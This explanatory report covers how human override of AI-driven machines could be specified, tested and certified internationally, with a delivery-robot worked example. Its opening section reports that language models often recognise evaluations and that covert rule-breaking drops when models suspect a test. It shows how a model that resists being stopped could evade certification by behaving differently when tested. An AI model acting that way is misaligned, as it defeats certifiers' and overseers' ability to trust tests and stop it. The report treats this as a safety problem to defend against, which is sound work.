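Certification relies on a product behaving in use as it did in the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model could learn in training to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

Evaluators have found that language models can often tell when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reported that the best model separated test transcripts from real ones with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research reported that training cut one model's rate of covert rule-breaking from 13% to 0.4% across a set of tests. The model was o3. But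 they found that models broke rules less when their reasoning mentioned a possible test, so recognizing the tests may explain part of the improvement.

A certifier can greatly underestimate how often a model resists being stopped if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model resists a stop with probability q in ordinary use, never resists when it recognises a test, and recognises a share r of tests. Its failure rate in testing is then (1 − r)q. Under the zero-failure rule, 3,000 trials without a failure show that this rate is below one in 1,000. If the model recognises no tests, q is also below one in 1,000. If it recognises 90% of them, q could be as high as one in 100, and at 99% it could be one in ten. If it recognises every test, no number of trials can set a limit on q.

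Nobody can measure r precisely, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The model could also recognise a test from the robot's camera images, for example if they show a crash dummy or marks on a laboratory floor. Assessors can reduce the problem by testing unannounced stops at real workplaces and by comparing test results with the logs of genuine stops.

### Trained acceptance and a separate stop path

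One response is to train models to accept being stopped. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models on 14 September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document meant to guide development from 2027. Models must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026). *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the company had not yet used the draft in training and was asking for comments.

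Unlike a switch, training of this kind could teach a model to accept being stopped, so that it puts down a hot pan first, responds to a bystander who shouts "stop", and does not resume the task afterwards. It could also make dangerous situations rarer. But the evidence that it works is statistical and comes from tests that the model may recognise. A jailbreak might undo the training, and each retrained version needs new evidence. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists the possibility that a model "can no longer be reliably directed, modified, or shut down" among the risks it tracks.

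The other response is a stop path that the model cannot influence, such as the two-channel circuit on a factory robot. An assessor can test it by replacing the model with a simple program that always commands full speed. If the stop works against that program, the result does not depend on whether the model would have recognised the test, and it remains valid after retraining as long as the hardware stays the same.

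Keeping the stop independent of the model takes some care. Developers can let Gemini's reasoning model call any function they define, so they must not give it one that resets the stop or changes its limits. The reset also needs a key, because a humanoid with hands could turn a knob. If the supervisor relies on the model's progress reports to decide when to press the button, the model still influences the stop, however well the circuit is separated.

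A separate stop circuit works only if someone presses the button in time, and it cannot turn off a cooker that the robot has already lit. Gemini Robotics 2 lets several robots work together, so stopping one humanoid may leave another to finish the same dangerous task unless the circuit covers the whole group. A humanoid's manufacturer would also have to keep the balance software used in a controlled stop separate from the general-purpose model, and let the stop circuit trigger that software directly.

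## How an override guarantee could be specified and tested: a worked example

A manufacturer can make an override guarantee testable by specifying who can stop the machine, from where, how quickly and under which faults. Promising only that "a person can always stop the machine" guarantees very little, because a stop that works every time can still come too late.

This example uses an invented delivery robot that carries groceries along pavements at up to 2 metres per second. A neural network steers it using cameras, and a separate laser scanner stops it when something is close ahead. An operator in a control centre supervises 20 of these robots over the mobile network and can stop any of them. Real products are similar. South Korea's Gaemi robot has the same top speed, according to smartcity.go.kr (2024). *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026)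 reported that one operator in Seoul can oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three when the service began.

The manufacturer wants to sell the robot in South Korea, Japan and the EU, which regulate such machines differently. South Korea requires a certificate based on 16 test items, which include emergency stops, according to Asia Business Daily's *Newbility Expands Nationwide with Safety-Certified Autonomous Robots*. Japan lets remotely operated small vehicles use public roads once their operator has notified the prefecture, as Kagoshima Prefecture's *歩道走行型ロボットの公道実証実験に係る道路使用許可の取扱いについて* (2023) explains. In the EU, the Machinery Regulation would probably apply. If the manufacturer stated its override requirement in numbers, all three authorities could at least examine the same evidence.

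### A first draft of the requirement

The manufacturer might begin with this sentence:

> The operator on duty at the control centre can bring the robot from any speed up to 2 m/s to a standstill with its brakes on within 3.3 seconds of a hazard appearing. This holds in all but 1 in 1,000 demands, despite any single fault in the robot, the link or the centre.

The 3.3 seconds consist of 0.3 for the link, 2 for the operator's response and 1 for braking.

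"Remote control" can mean different things depending on where the operator is. South Korea certified Hyundai's Mobed Pro robot on condition that it stays off pedestrian crossings and that its operator controls it from within sight, according to Edaily. That operator can see the street directly, while the example robot's operator depends on a camera and a network. A certificate for the Mobed Pro would therefore be little evidence that the example robot's override works.

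The European Union's Machinery Regulation also limits the remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine to stopping it, starting it or moving it to a safe position. The supervisor may do these things only while able to see the machine's surroundings, directly or indirectly, and while the machine's protective devices are working. Read literally, this rule would block the stop command when a camera fails, which is when the supervisor would most want to use it. The manufacturer can avoid this by making the robot stop by itself when the camera fails.

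### The time budget

The robot's stopping distance is calculated as it was for the drone near its boundary, except that the delay is now the link delay plus the operator's response time. At 2 metres per second, with a link delay of 0.3 seconds, a response time of 2 seconds and braking of 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 2 × (0.3 + 2) + 2²/(2 × 2) = 4.6 + 1.0 = 5.6 metres to stop. The table shows what happens to a person standing 6 metres ahead.

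| Link delay | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds | 5.6 metres | Stops 0.4 metres short |
| 0.5 seconds | 6.0 metres | Just reaches the person |
| 1 second | 7.0 metres | Hits the person at full speed |

With a 1-second delay, the robot covers the whole 6 metres before it starts to brake. Then only an onboard automatic stop can protect the person. If the scanner and brakes respond in 0.2 seconds, the robot stops within 1.4 metres.

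*End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (Provost, Hawlader and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure the delay. The researchers put motion sensors on the steering wheels of a car and its remote driving station, a light in front of the car's camera and a light detector on the operator's screen. On commercial 4G and 5G networks, the picture took about 0.2 seconds to reach the operator and a steering command took about 0.3 seconds to take effect. These delays add together because the operator sees the hazard late and the car then responds late, so a total allowance of 0.3 seconds would be too short.

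The camera and the steering mechanism accounted for nearly 0.4 of the 0.5 seconds, so a faster network would have helped little. The car was parked with a clear view of the sky, and the team took only just over 100 measurements on each network. Even if 100 measured delays all fall below a limit, up to 3% of delays in use could exceed it. An assessor would want thousands of measurements from the streets where the robot will work.

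The test also has to define when the clock starts and stops. The team's earlier method, described in *Motion-to-Motion Latency Measurement Framework for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2025), gave about 0.8 seconds for the command, apparently because it timed when a magnet passed a fixed sensor instead of when the wheel began to move. The example robot would travel a metre in the time between the two measurements.

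Slopes affect stopping distance more than any of these factors. The Gaemi can handle inclines of up to 10.2 degrees. On a descent that steep, gravity would cancel most of the example robot's braking, leaving a deceleration of about 0.26 metres per second squared. The braking distance would grow from 1 metre to 7.6, and the automatic stop would need 8 metres instead of 1.4. The manufacturer would have to fit stronger brakes, limit the speed on slopes or exclude steep streets from the operational design domain.

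Two seconds is also an optimistic response time for the operator. According to Lee, Baemin's operators no longer watch every robot continuously and receive a task only when a robot needs help. If they responded like the drivers in the takeover studies, with the same assumed spread of times, only about a third would act within 2 seconds. Covering 999 in 1,000 responses would require about 10.5 seconds, during which the robot would travel 21 metres.

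The first draft requires a person's reaction to be as reliable as equipment, and testing cannot fix that. The manufacturer can instead set three separate limits.

| Function | Time or distance limit | Permitted failures |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop on board | Standstill within 1.4 metres of detecting an obstacle | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
| Remote stop equipment | Standstill within 1.5 seconds of the command | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
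| Operator | Command within 10 seconds of a visible hazard | Fewer than 1 in 20 |

The automatic stop protects people close to the robot. The operator deals with hazards that develop more slowly, such as a robot heading for a police cordon or wet concrete.

### How many trials

Under the zero-failure rule, the limit of 1 in 1,000 for the remote stop equipment requires about 3,000 failure-free trials at 95% confidence. At two minutes each, the trials would take 100 hours, which is practical. The testers should spread them over the slopes, loads, battery levels and weather in the operational design domain.

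Trials with people are harder to count because one operator's results tend to resemble each other. If 60 operators each complete 50 trials, the total is again 3,000. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between each operator's results, a standard correction divides that total by 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 510 independent trials. That is enough to support a failure rate of about 1 in 170. Operators would probably also respond faster with repetition, as drivers did in the takeover studies.

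A better test would give each operator one or two unannounced hazards during ordinary shifts. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 20 takes 59 trials without a miss, but a good team with a true miss rate of 2% would pass that test only about 30% of the time. The assessor could instead allow up to 4 misses in 181 trials, which supports the same claim at the same confidence. The same team would pass that test about 70% of the time.

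### Two stops that share a weakness

When an operator sends a stop command and the scanner also detects the obstacle, the robot has two ways of stopping. If each fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a broken brake. The shared causes alone produce a joint failure rate of

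0.05 × 1/1,000 = 5 in 100,000

which is 50 times the independent estimate. A third channel with the same weakness would barely improve this figure, whereas reducing the shared portion to 1% would cut it to about 1 in 100,000. The operator's own misses are extra. At 1 in 20, they would add roughly another 5 in 100,000.

The 3,000 trials are too few to measure the portion of failures that come from a shared cause. If the equipment failed once in 1,000 demands, testers would expect three failures, with only 0.15 from a shared cause. Showing directly that joint failures are rarer than 5 in 100,000 would take 60,000 trials.

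Assessors therefore have to look for common causes in the design. A test protocol from Japan's labour ministry (MHLW) for autonomous carts includes checking circuit diagrams and calculations to confirm that the safety-related part is independent of the part that controls normal operation. For the delivery robot, an assessor would trace both stops from sensor to wheel and list everything they share, including the battery and the brakes.

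The operator and the neural network also use the same camera. On 26 October 2026, a delivery robot run by Starship Technologies entered a crossing in Tallinn against a red light. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* reports the company's explanation that night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the signals caused the robot to misread the light. An operator looking at the same picture might have made the same mistake. Misreading a red light also would not trigger a request for help, so under an arrangement like Baemin's, there might be no operator watching.

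Other common causes affect a whole fleet. ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that one error made several robots run by Coco reroute at once and block a pavement. If the example operator had to stop 20 robots one at a time, at 2 seconds each, the last would travel about 80 metres before braking. A button that stops them all would be quicker, but it might leave some standing on crossings.

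### The test programme

The manufacturer could combine these checks into six groups of tests.

| Test | What the testers do | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | Freeze the main computer, cover a camera, disable a brake | Standstill within the limit under every single fault |
| Lost links | Cut the video, the commands or both, and freeze the picture | Robot stops by itself, and the screen marks the picture as old |
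| Ordinary operators | Stage unannounced hazards during normal shifts | No more than 4 misses in 181 |
| Mistaken overrides | Display several similar robots and stage harmless events | Wrong and needless stops below a limit set in advance |
| Updates | Repeat every test whose assumptions have changed | The original limits |
| Field data | Compare commands sent with movements recorded | Failure rate no higher than claimed |

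**Fault injection** can start from an ordinary stopping test. The University of Lincoln's *Safety Stopping and Collision Avoidance Test Procedure v1.2* (2025) places obstacles at various positions and measures the robot's reaction time, braking time and final distance from the obstacle. Testers would repeat this test with one fault introduced at a time. For the neural network, *A Certification Scheme for Artificial Intelligence based Systems*, by Billeter, Brunner and colleagues, separates regular inputs, strongly disturbed inputs and inputs from outside the operational design domain. Its methods include adding noise and changing the lighting. Twelve possible faults make 66 pairs, and it would be sensible to also test the pairs that one event could plausibly cause, such as water reaching both the scanner and the brake controller.

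To handle lost links, the Machinery Regulation requires a remote-controlled machine to stop automatically if it receives no validation signal within a specified time, but the manufacturer has to choose that time. With a limit of half a second, the example robot would travel 2 metres before stopping, and with 3 seconds it would travel 7. A shorter limit would cause more needless stops when the signal drops briefly. Testers should also freeze the picture while letting commands through, because an operator who sees an empty street from ten seconds ago has no reason to intervene. Provost and colleagues' light and detector could measure how old the picture is.

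Trials with ordinary operators could use ASTM International's *ASTM E2802*, one of a family of tests that assess both a robot's capabilities and its remote operator's proficiency. ASTM designed the tests so that results from different sites and dates are comparable, which would help a manufacturer selling in several countries. But they are for emergency responders' robots, so someone would have to write tests for street hazards and add the 19 other robots competing for the operator's attention.

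The same trials can measure **mistaken overrides**. The Machinery Regulation requires each control unit to clearly identify the machine it controls, but a hurried operator may still choose the wrong one of 20. Testers can also stage harmless events, such as a pedestrian who walks towards the robot and then steps aside, and count needless stops. Regulation 157 has a simpler precedent, a check that a driver cannot easily switch off the system by accident.

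**Updates** can invalidate a test even if the stop itself is unchanged. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the American company Serve Robotics introduced a learned navigation model that cut interventions by a third and raised speeds in crowded places by more than 50%. If the example robot's speed in crowds rose from 1 to 1.5 metres per second, it would still be below its approved maximum. But with a half-second delay and a 2-second response, its remote stopping distance would grow from 2.8 to 4.3 metres. With fewer interventions, operators would also get less practice. The operator trials would therefore need repeating, though the equipment trials would remain valid.

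Changes to the body matter too. 전 (2026), in *장마철에도 25분만에 '띵동'…로봇, 배달시장 '게임체인저' 부상*, reported that Baemin had replaced its robot's plastic shell with a lighter foam, which brought the weight below 100 kg and raised the permitted speed from 10 to 15 km/h. With the example robot's original delays and braking, the same speed increase would lengthen the remote stopping distance from 8.3 to 13.9 metres.

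A pre-approved update plan could list which changes trigger which tests. Simulation can replace some physical testing, but it cannot show that a new brake works. Baemin shortened its outdoor testing by 40% by first checking its robot's driving on virtual roads, according to *배민 배달로봇 '딜리', AI로 골목길 배우고 가상도로서 실력 검증* (류, 2026).

Field data would eventually provide more evidence than the original trials. If 200 robots each received one remote stop a day, they would produce 3,000 demands in 15 days. Baemin's figure of 99.2% of distance without human intervention cannot replace this data, because it does not show how often operators tried to stop a robot or how often those attempts failed. The analyst also needs logs from both the robot and the control centre, since a command that never arrived appears only in the control centre's log.

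Investigators need those logs too. After the Tallinn accident, the city's transport company said that the robot had left the scene, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). Starship replied that its data showed the robot moving to a safe spot beside the road and staying there for several minutes, according to The Machine Record.

### When stopping adds danger

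The bus passengers in Tallinn were hurt because the driver braked sharply and standing passengers fell. A robot that an operator stops in the middle of a road could cause similar injuries by making a driver brake. The revised limits still permit such a stop because they treat standing still as safe everywhere.

On 15 January 2026, a passenger train in Miami destroyed a Coco delivery robot that had stopped on the tracks. Nobody was injured. A witness said the robot had been there for about 15 minutes, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Caught on camera* (2026). OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robot Destroyed by Train After Malfunction in Miami* (2026) attributes the stoppage to a hardware failure and notes that people were monitoring the robot remotely. A working stop button would not have helped, because the robot was already stationary.

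A calculation with invented figures shows how an override can do more harm than good. Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 road crossings a month, and 10 of them involve a danger that an operator could see in time. Operators prevent 8 of these dangerous situations. They also stop robots needlessly on 1 crossing in 1,000, or 100 times a month, and one-fifth of those stops leave a robot in the path of traffic, so the override creates 20 dangerous situations while preventing 8.

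Changing what the command does would help more than better operators would. On a crossing, the first press could let the robot continue to the nearest kerb unless its scanner detected someone in the way, and a second press could stop it where it was. If this left only 2 needless stops a month in the path of traffic, the override would be worth having. Crossing an 8-metre road takes 4 seconds, the link takes half a second and braking takes 1 second, so a limit of 6 seconds would be realistic. The operator trials would have to include the choice between one press and two.

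The manufacturer could then replace the first draft with this requirement for the remote stop:

> When the operator on duty at the control centre sends a stop command, the robot stands still with its brakes on within 1.5 seconds or, if it is on a road, at the nearest kerb within 6 seconds. A second command stops it where it is. The equipment fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, and no single fault in the robot or the centre prevents a stop. If the link fails for more than half a second, the robot carries out the first command by itself.

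However, a robot with a dead motor cannot reach a kerb, so a fault like the one that stranded the Miami robot would still leave it in the road. The manufacturer could exclude level crossings from the operational design domain and fit a brake release that lets a passer-by push the robot clear.

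## Proposals for a common international scheme

The manufacturer of the example delivery robot would still need separate permission in South Korea, Japan and the EU, even if all three authorities accepted the same stopping tests. Four designs for a common scheme would reduce this repetition. They differ in how much an importing country has to accept without checking it independently.

| Design | What the importing country accepts | What it still decides |
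|---|---|---|
| Certified jurisdictions | An international body's finding that the exporting country regulates properly | Whether to add requirements of its own |
| One certificate for everywhere | The certificate itself | Where and how people may use the robot |
| Shared test reports | Measurements from a recognised laboratory | Whether the measured performance is good enough |
| Common standards, national approval | Only the wording of the requirements | Everything else, including whether to repeat the tests |

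### Certifying countries instead of machines

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would audit countries, leaving companies to their own national regulators. The auditors would check whether a country had adopted the agreed minimum rules and could enforce them. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

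If a company trained the delivery robot's network in one country and assembled the robot in another, both countries would need certificates before a third could import it. In a stricter version of the proposal, a country would have to write the import ban into its own law to be certified. States normally need political will to punish a country that breaks an agreement, but here the punishment would be automatic and they would need political will to avoid it.

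Trager and colleagues wrote mainly about frontier AI, general-purpose models capable enough to endanger the public, though they think the approach could apply more broadly. One of their suggested triggers for a licence is a training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. A small neural network that steers a robot along a pavement would probably fall far below that, so a scheme for machines would need a different trigger, such as whether a failure could injure somebody. Imports are also hard to police, because customs officers can hold a robot at the port but cannot tell where its neural network was trained, and the next version of its software will arrive over the mobile network.

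### ICAO's audits of states

The closest precedent is in aviation, where ICAO has audited states' safety oversight since 1999. Its auditors put a standard set of questions to the national authorities, rather than inspecting airlines or aircraft. The questions span eight areas, including airworthiness, licensing and accident investigation. According to ICAO, they cover both what a state has set up, such as laws and qualified inspectors, and whether it uses them to issue approvals, monitor the holders of those approvals and get problems fixed. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer, and anyone can look it up online.

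A regulator can score well on an audit despite a serious gap. If an audit of AI regulators had 200 questions, five of them about human override, a regulator that failed all five could still score 97.5%. For urgent cases, ICAO has a separate warning called a "significant safety concern". It applies when a state lets the holder of an approval keep using it without meeting the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. ICAO then sends the technical details to every member state.

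By January 2025 the programme had covered 187 states, which oversee 99% of international air traffic. ICAO (2025) reported an average score of 67.71% at the end of 2024, with lower scores for resolving safety issues (57.14%) and for qualified technical staff (63.21%). Nine significant safety concerns remained open in six countries: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. Aviation has these scores after eight decades of common rules, and AI regulators would begin at a much earlier stage.

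To support the model, Trager and colleagues cite a fall in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944, the year ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, despite a many thousandfold increase in passengers. But engines, radar and training also improved over those 75 years, and ICAO's audits began only in 1999, so the comparison can't show how much the audits contributed.

A good audit result is also weak evidence that any particular approval was sound. The FAA had the staff, laws and procedures that ICAO's auditors look for, but still accepted Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots would respond to MCAS. An auditor of regulators would have caught this only by reopening an individual safety assessment. ICAO is moving slightly in that direction. Since August 2026, its audits have included new questions on safety management, and ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) describes how it trained auditors to distinguish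 processes that people use from those that merely exist.

### What follows a bad result

ICAO cannot close an airport or ground an airline, so the consequences of its audits depend on other governments. For example, ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015 and in March told governments about a significant safety concern. Japan blocked new flights by Thai airlines but let existing ones continue, and South Korea considered doing the same, according to The Jakarta Post (2015).

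The United States made its own assessment in July and downgraded Thailand about five months after ICAO formally issued the concern. Thai airlines could keep their existing US services but not add routes, according to ch-aviation's *US FAA downgrades Thailand to Category 2*. The downgrade had little effect on them at first, because Thai Airways had dropped its last US route weeks earlier.

Thailand responded by making its airlines requalify for their operating certificates, with help from British, French, Japanese and EU experts, according to CAAT, the Thai regulator. Flight Safety Foundation's *ICAO Lifts Thailand’s Safety ‘Red Flag’* (2017) reported that ICAO lifted the concern in October 2017. The threat of losing markets clearly got the government's attention, but fixing the problems took more than two years, and careful Thai airlines suffered along with careless ones.

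A robot scheme would face the same choice between stopping everything and stopping only what is new. If a country lost its certificate, importers could refuse further robots and leave those already in service alone, as Japan did with flights. That would be sensible if the regulator had merely fallen behind with its paperwork, but much less so if it had approved a stop control that didn't work.

### One certificate, or shared measurements

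A single certificate valid everywhere would save manufacturers the most money. UN vehicle approvals come close to this among countries that apply the same regulation. However, countries would first have to agree on what counts as a pass, and the negotiators of the 2026 texts on ships and driverless vehicles did not settle most of the numerical requirements for override. Even a universal certificate would have to list the slopes, networks and weather it covers, because a delivery robot that stops safely on flat streets may roll on a steep one.

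Sharing test reports requires less agreement. The electrical industry has done this for decades through the CB scheme, run by IECEE, the International Electrotechnical Commission's certification system for electrical equipment. The manufacturer of a battery charger, for example, has a recognised laboratory test it against the international standard and any national variations. A certification body then issues a test certificate with the report attached. The manufacturer takes both to a certification body in another member country, which can grant its national mark without repeating the tests. Trager and colleagues note that the commission's systems rely on peer review among the assessment bodies and do not allow duplicate testing, which stops countries from using extra tests to keep foreign products out.

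A laboratory could report that a delivery robot's remote stop equipment worked in 3,000 consecutive trials and took at most 1.5 seconds. South Korea could accept those figures and still decide that 1.5 seconds is too long for a crowded pavement. Countries are more likely to agree on how to measure a stopping time than on how much risk to accept, so sharing test results while letting each country set its own limits is a promising way to certify the equipment used in an override.

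Mutual recognition of test reports is less suited to human override than to the machine itself. Operators in Seoul and Berlin would have different training, shifts and numbers of robots to watch, so a trial with one group is weak evidence about the other. A report would also have to identify the exact software version, and the importing authority would need to know which later updates made the report out of date.

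If countries share common standards but each approves machines itself, each government can still run its own tests. This kind of scheme is the easiest to agree on, but it is the least useful to manufacturers because they may have to repeat tests in each country. China, for example, has added its own provisions to the draft UN text on driverless vehicles.

### From accreditation body to certificate

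An importing country also needs a reason to trust the certifier. The usual solution is a chain of checks, each governed by its own standard. A national accreditation body, which follows ISO/IEC 17011, checks a certification company against ISO/IEC 17065, the product certification standard. The company may send the robot to a laboratory that meets ISO/IEC 17025. One group evaluates the results, and someone who took no part in the evaluation decides whether to certify the robot. The company then issues the certificate and, if the scheme requires it, keeps checking that the product still conforms.

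The certification scheme, rather than any of these standards, specifies how fast a robot must stop. The scheme is the document that lists the requirements, the tests and the rules for keeping a certificate. If it has no test for a frozen computer, accreditation will not add one.

ISO/IEC 42007, which is still a draft, will provide a high-level framework and guidance for developing and operating schemes for AI, according to ISO. DAkkS, Germany's accreditation body, describes it as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17067, the general guide to product certification schemes. Its drafters come from the international committee on AI and from CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment. The committee draft went to a ballot in November 2025. The next version appeared in August 2026 and was open to public comment in Germany until 3 November, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026).

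No government or UN agency appears to have proposed a common certificate in 2026 for AI-integrated machines across aviation, roads, shipping and medicine. The closest to an official cross-sector scheme this year is only guidance on how to design one. The guidance could still be useful if it led robot and vehicle certifiers to describe updates, test data and human oversight in the same way, because a regulator could then compare their certificates.

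### Who pays the certifier, and who chooses the flag

Manufacturers usually choose and pay their certifiers, and a certifier that fails too many products may lose customers. Defenders of this arrangement reply that a lax certifier can lose its accreditation, and that ISO/IEC 17065 requires different people to evaluate a product and to decide whether to certify it. These safeguards help, but both people still work for a company that wants the manufacturer's next contract.

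In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a different way of hiring and paying pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had been hiring their own. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the result does not show which mattered most. A certification scheme for robots could copy the arrangement if there were enough qualified certifiers to assign.

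A universal certificate for robots could create a problem similar to flags of convenience in shipping. A flag of convenience is the flag of a country where a shipowner registers a vessel despite having little other connection to that country, often for lower taxes, cheaper crews or lighter rules. The law of the sea calls for a "genuine link" between ship and flag, but states have never agreed on what that means. A country could similarly attract robot manufacturers by approving their machines quickly and with little scrutiny, and every other country would have to accept those approvals.

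Supporters of jurisdictional certification would answer that their auditors would examine exactly this kind of country. The IMO already audits flag states, and Trager and colleagues point out that other countries' ports can detain ships from a state that falls short or refuse them entry. Port inspections have also pushed some large open registries to raise their standards. European port inspectors have generally rated Liberia's ships well in recent years, but ICAO had an unresolved concern about its aviation oversight. One grade for how well a country regulates "AI" would hide such differences, so an auditor would need to grade each sector separately. Importing countries should also keep the right to buy a certified robot and test it themselves.

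### Expertise, secrets, cost and speed

Few regulators employ people who can evaluate a neural network. Trager and colleagues suggest that the new organisation could monitor companies directly for any state that asked, while the state kept the power to impose penalties. This would be cheaper than building an agency in every country, but the organisation would be certifying countries partly on its own staff's work. It could put monitoring and certification in separate departments, though an outside review of both would be more convincing.

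Companies and their governments also worry that foreign inspectors will learn their secrets. Under the jurisdictional design, national regulators would see the sensitive material, and the international body would mostly see how the regulators work. Trager and colleagues also recommend precautions that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for intelligence from member states, such as confidentiality agreements and limiting access to a few staff. They concede that some states will still refuse to share. Secrecy is less of an obstacle to testing human override, since a laboratory can time a stop from outside the machine. Finding a weakness shared by two stop channels requires the circuit diagrams, but seldom the network's weights.

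Repeated approvals cost small manufacturers the most. As a hypothetical example, suppose a manufacturer sells in five countries and each country's assessment costs $200,000. If a shared test report cut the cost of each assessment after the first by 70%, the manufacturer would pay $440,000 in total instead of $1 million.

| Arrangement | Total cost | Per robot, 500 sold | Per robot, 50,000 sold |
|---|---|---|---|
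| Five separate assessments | $1,000,000 | $2,000 | $20 |
| Shared test report | $440,000 | $880 | $9 |
| One certificate | $200,000 | $400 | $4 |

Shared testing would remove more than half of the small manufacturer's burden while letting each country make its own decision. Even with a single certificate, that manufacturer would pay a hundred times as much per robot as the large one, so a scheme might also need lower fees for small companies. A voluntary scheme may also attract few customers. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI Certification Working Group Report* (2024) listed weak market demand, little investment and doubts about the readiness of AI standards among the obstacles to certification.

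International bodies work slowly compared with a robot company, which might retrain its network every month. ICAO carried out 20 audit activities in 2025, and states postponed seven more. At that rate, ICAO would need over nine years to visit 187 states once, and some of the 20 activities were not full audits. ICAO is still considering whether old results should expire.

Trager and colleagues argue that a private or public-private body could revise its standards faster than a treaty organisation. They cite ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet domain names, as effective, though its critics question its legitimacy. Another way to keep standards current is to write requirements that do not depend on the technology. For example, a limit of 1.5 seconds for a stop command remains meaningful however the network works. Requirements for training data or robustness tests will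 go out of date much faster, so a scheme could leave those to guidance that experts update more often.

### Autonomous weapons: the case without agreement

Civilian schemes can offer manufacturers access to foreign markets. That incentive is largely missing for autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, because an army does not need its rivals' approval to use them. Civilian AI laws commonly exclude military systems, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes, and the rules for military systems are often unpublished. Trager and colleagues leave weapons out of their proposal so that slow arms-control talks do not hold up civilian rules.

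Each country largely checks its own weapons. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. These reviews assess lawfulness and need not specify how quickly a person must be able to stop the weapon. Countries seldom publish their reviews, and other countries cannot check them.

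The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording does not require a person to approve each attack or to be able to call it off. A commander could exercise judgment by choosing the weapon, the area and the time, and then have no further contact with the weapon. If a system cannot keep to the intended time and area, however, the directive requires it to end the engagement or get an operator's input before continuing, which resembles the limits a runtime monitor enforces.

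The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". American officials prefer the word "appropriate" because it can mean different things for different weapons. One practical argument for some flexibility is that a ship's defences may have only seconds to fire at incoming missiles. But without criteria for each type of weapon, a reviewer can approve almost any degree of human involvement as appropriate.

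Some civilian solutions also do not transfer to weapons. The delivery robot stops by itself if its link fails for half a second. If a weapon did the same, an enemy could disable it by jamming the signal. If it kept attacking, jamming would remove the operator's last chance to prevent a mistake. Publishing how a weapon behaves would help other countries assess it, but would also help an opponent defeat it.

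Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus. The Japan Times (2021) reported that the previous review conference, in December 2021, ended without progress after the United States, Japan and others blocked moves towards binding rules. The expert group then spent three years on a text. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* recorded complaints from some participants early in 2026 that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared from the draft. In September, the group adopted a report that included elements for an instrument but left its legal nature open.

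The review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law was enough and raised procedural objections. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

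The conference instead told the expert group to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and postponed the decision on whether it would be binding. Switzerland's ambassador, who presided, called this a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The group can now write provisions, which could include tests of whether an operator can stop an attack. A binding protocol would apply only to the states that chose to join it.
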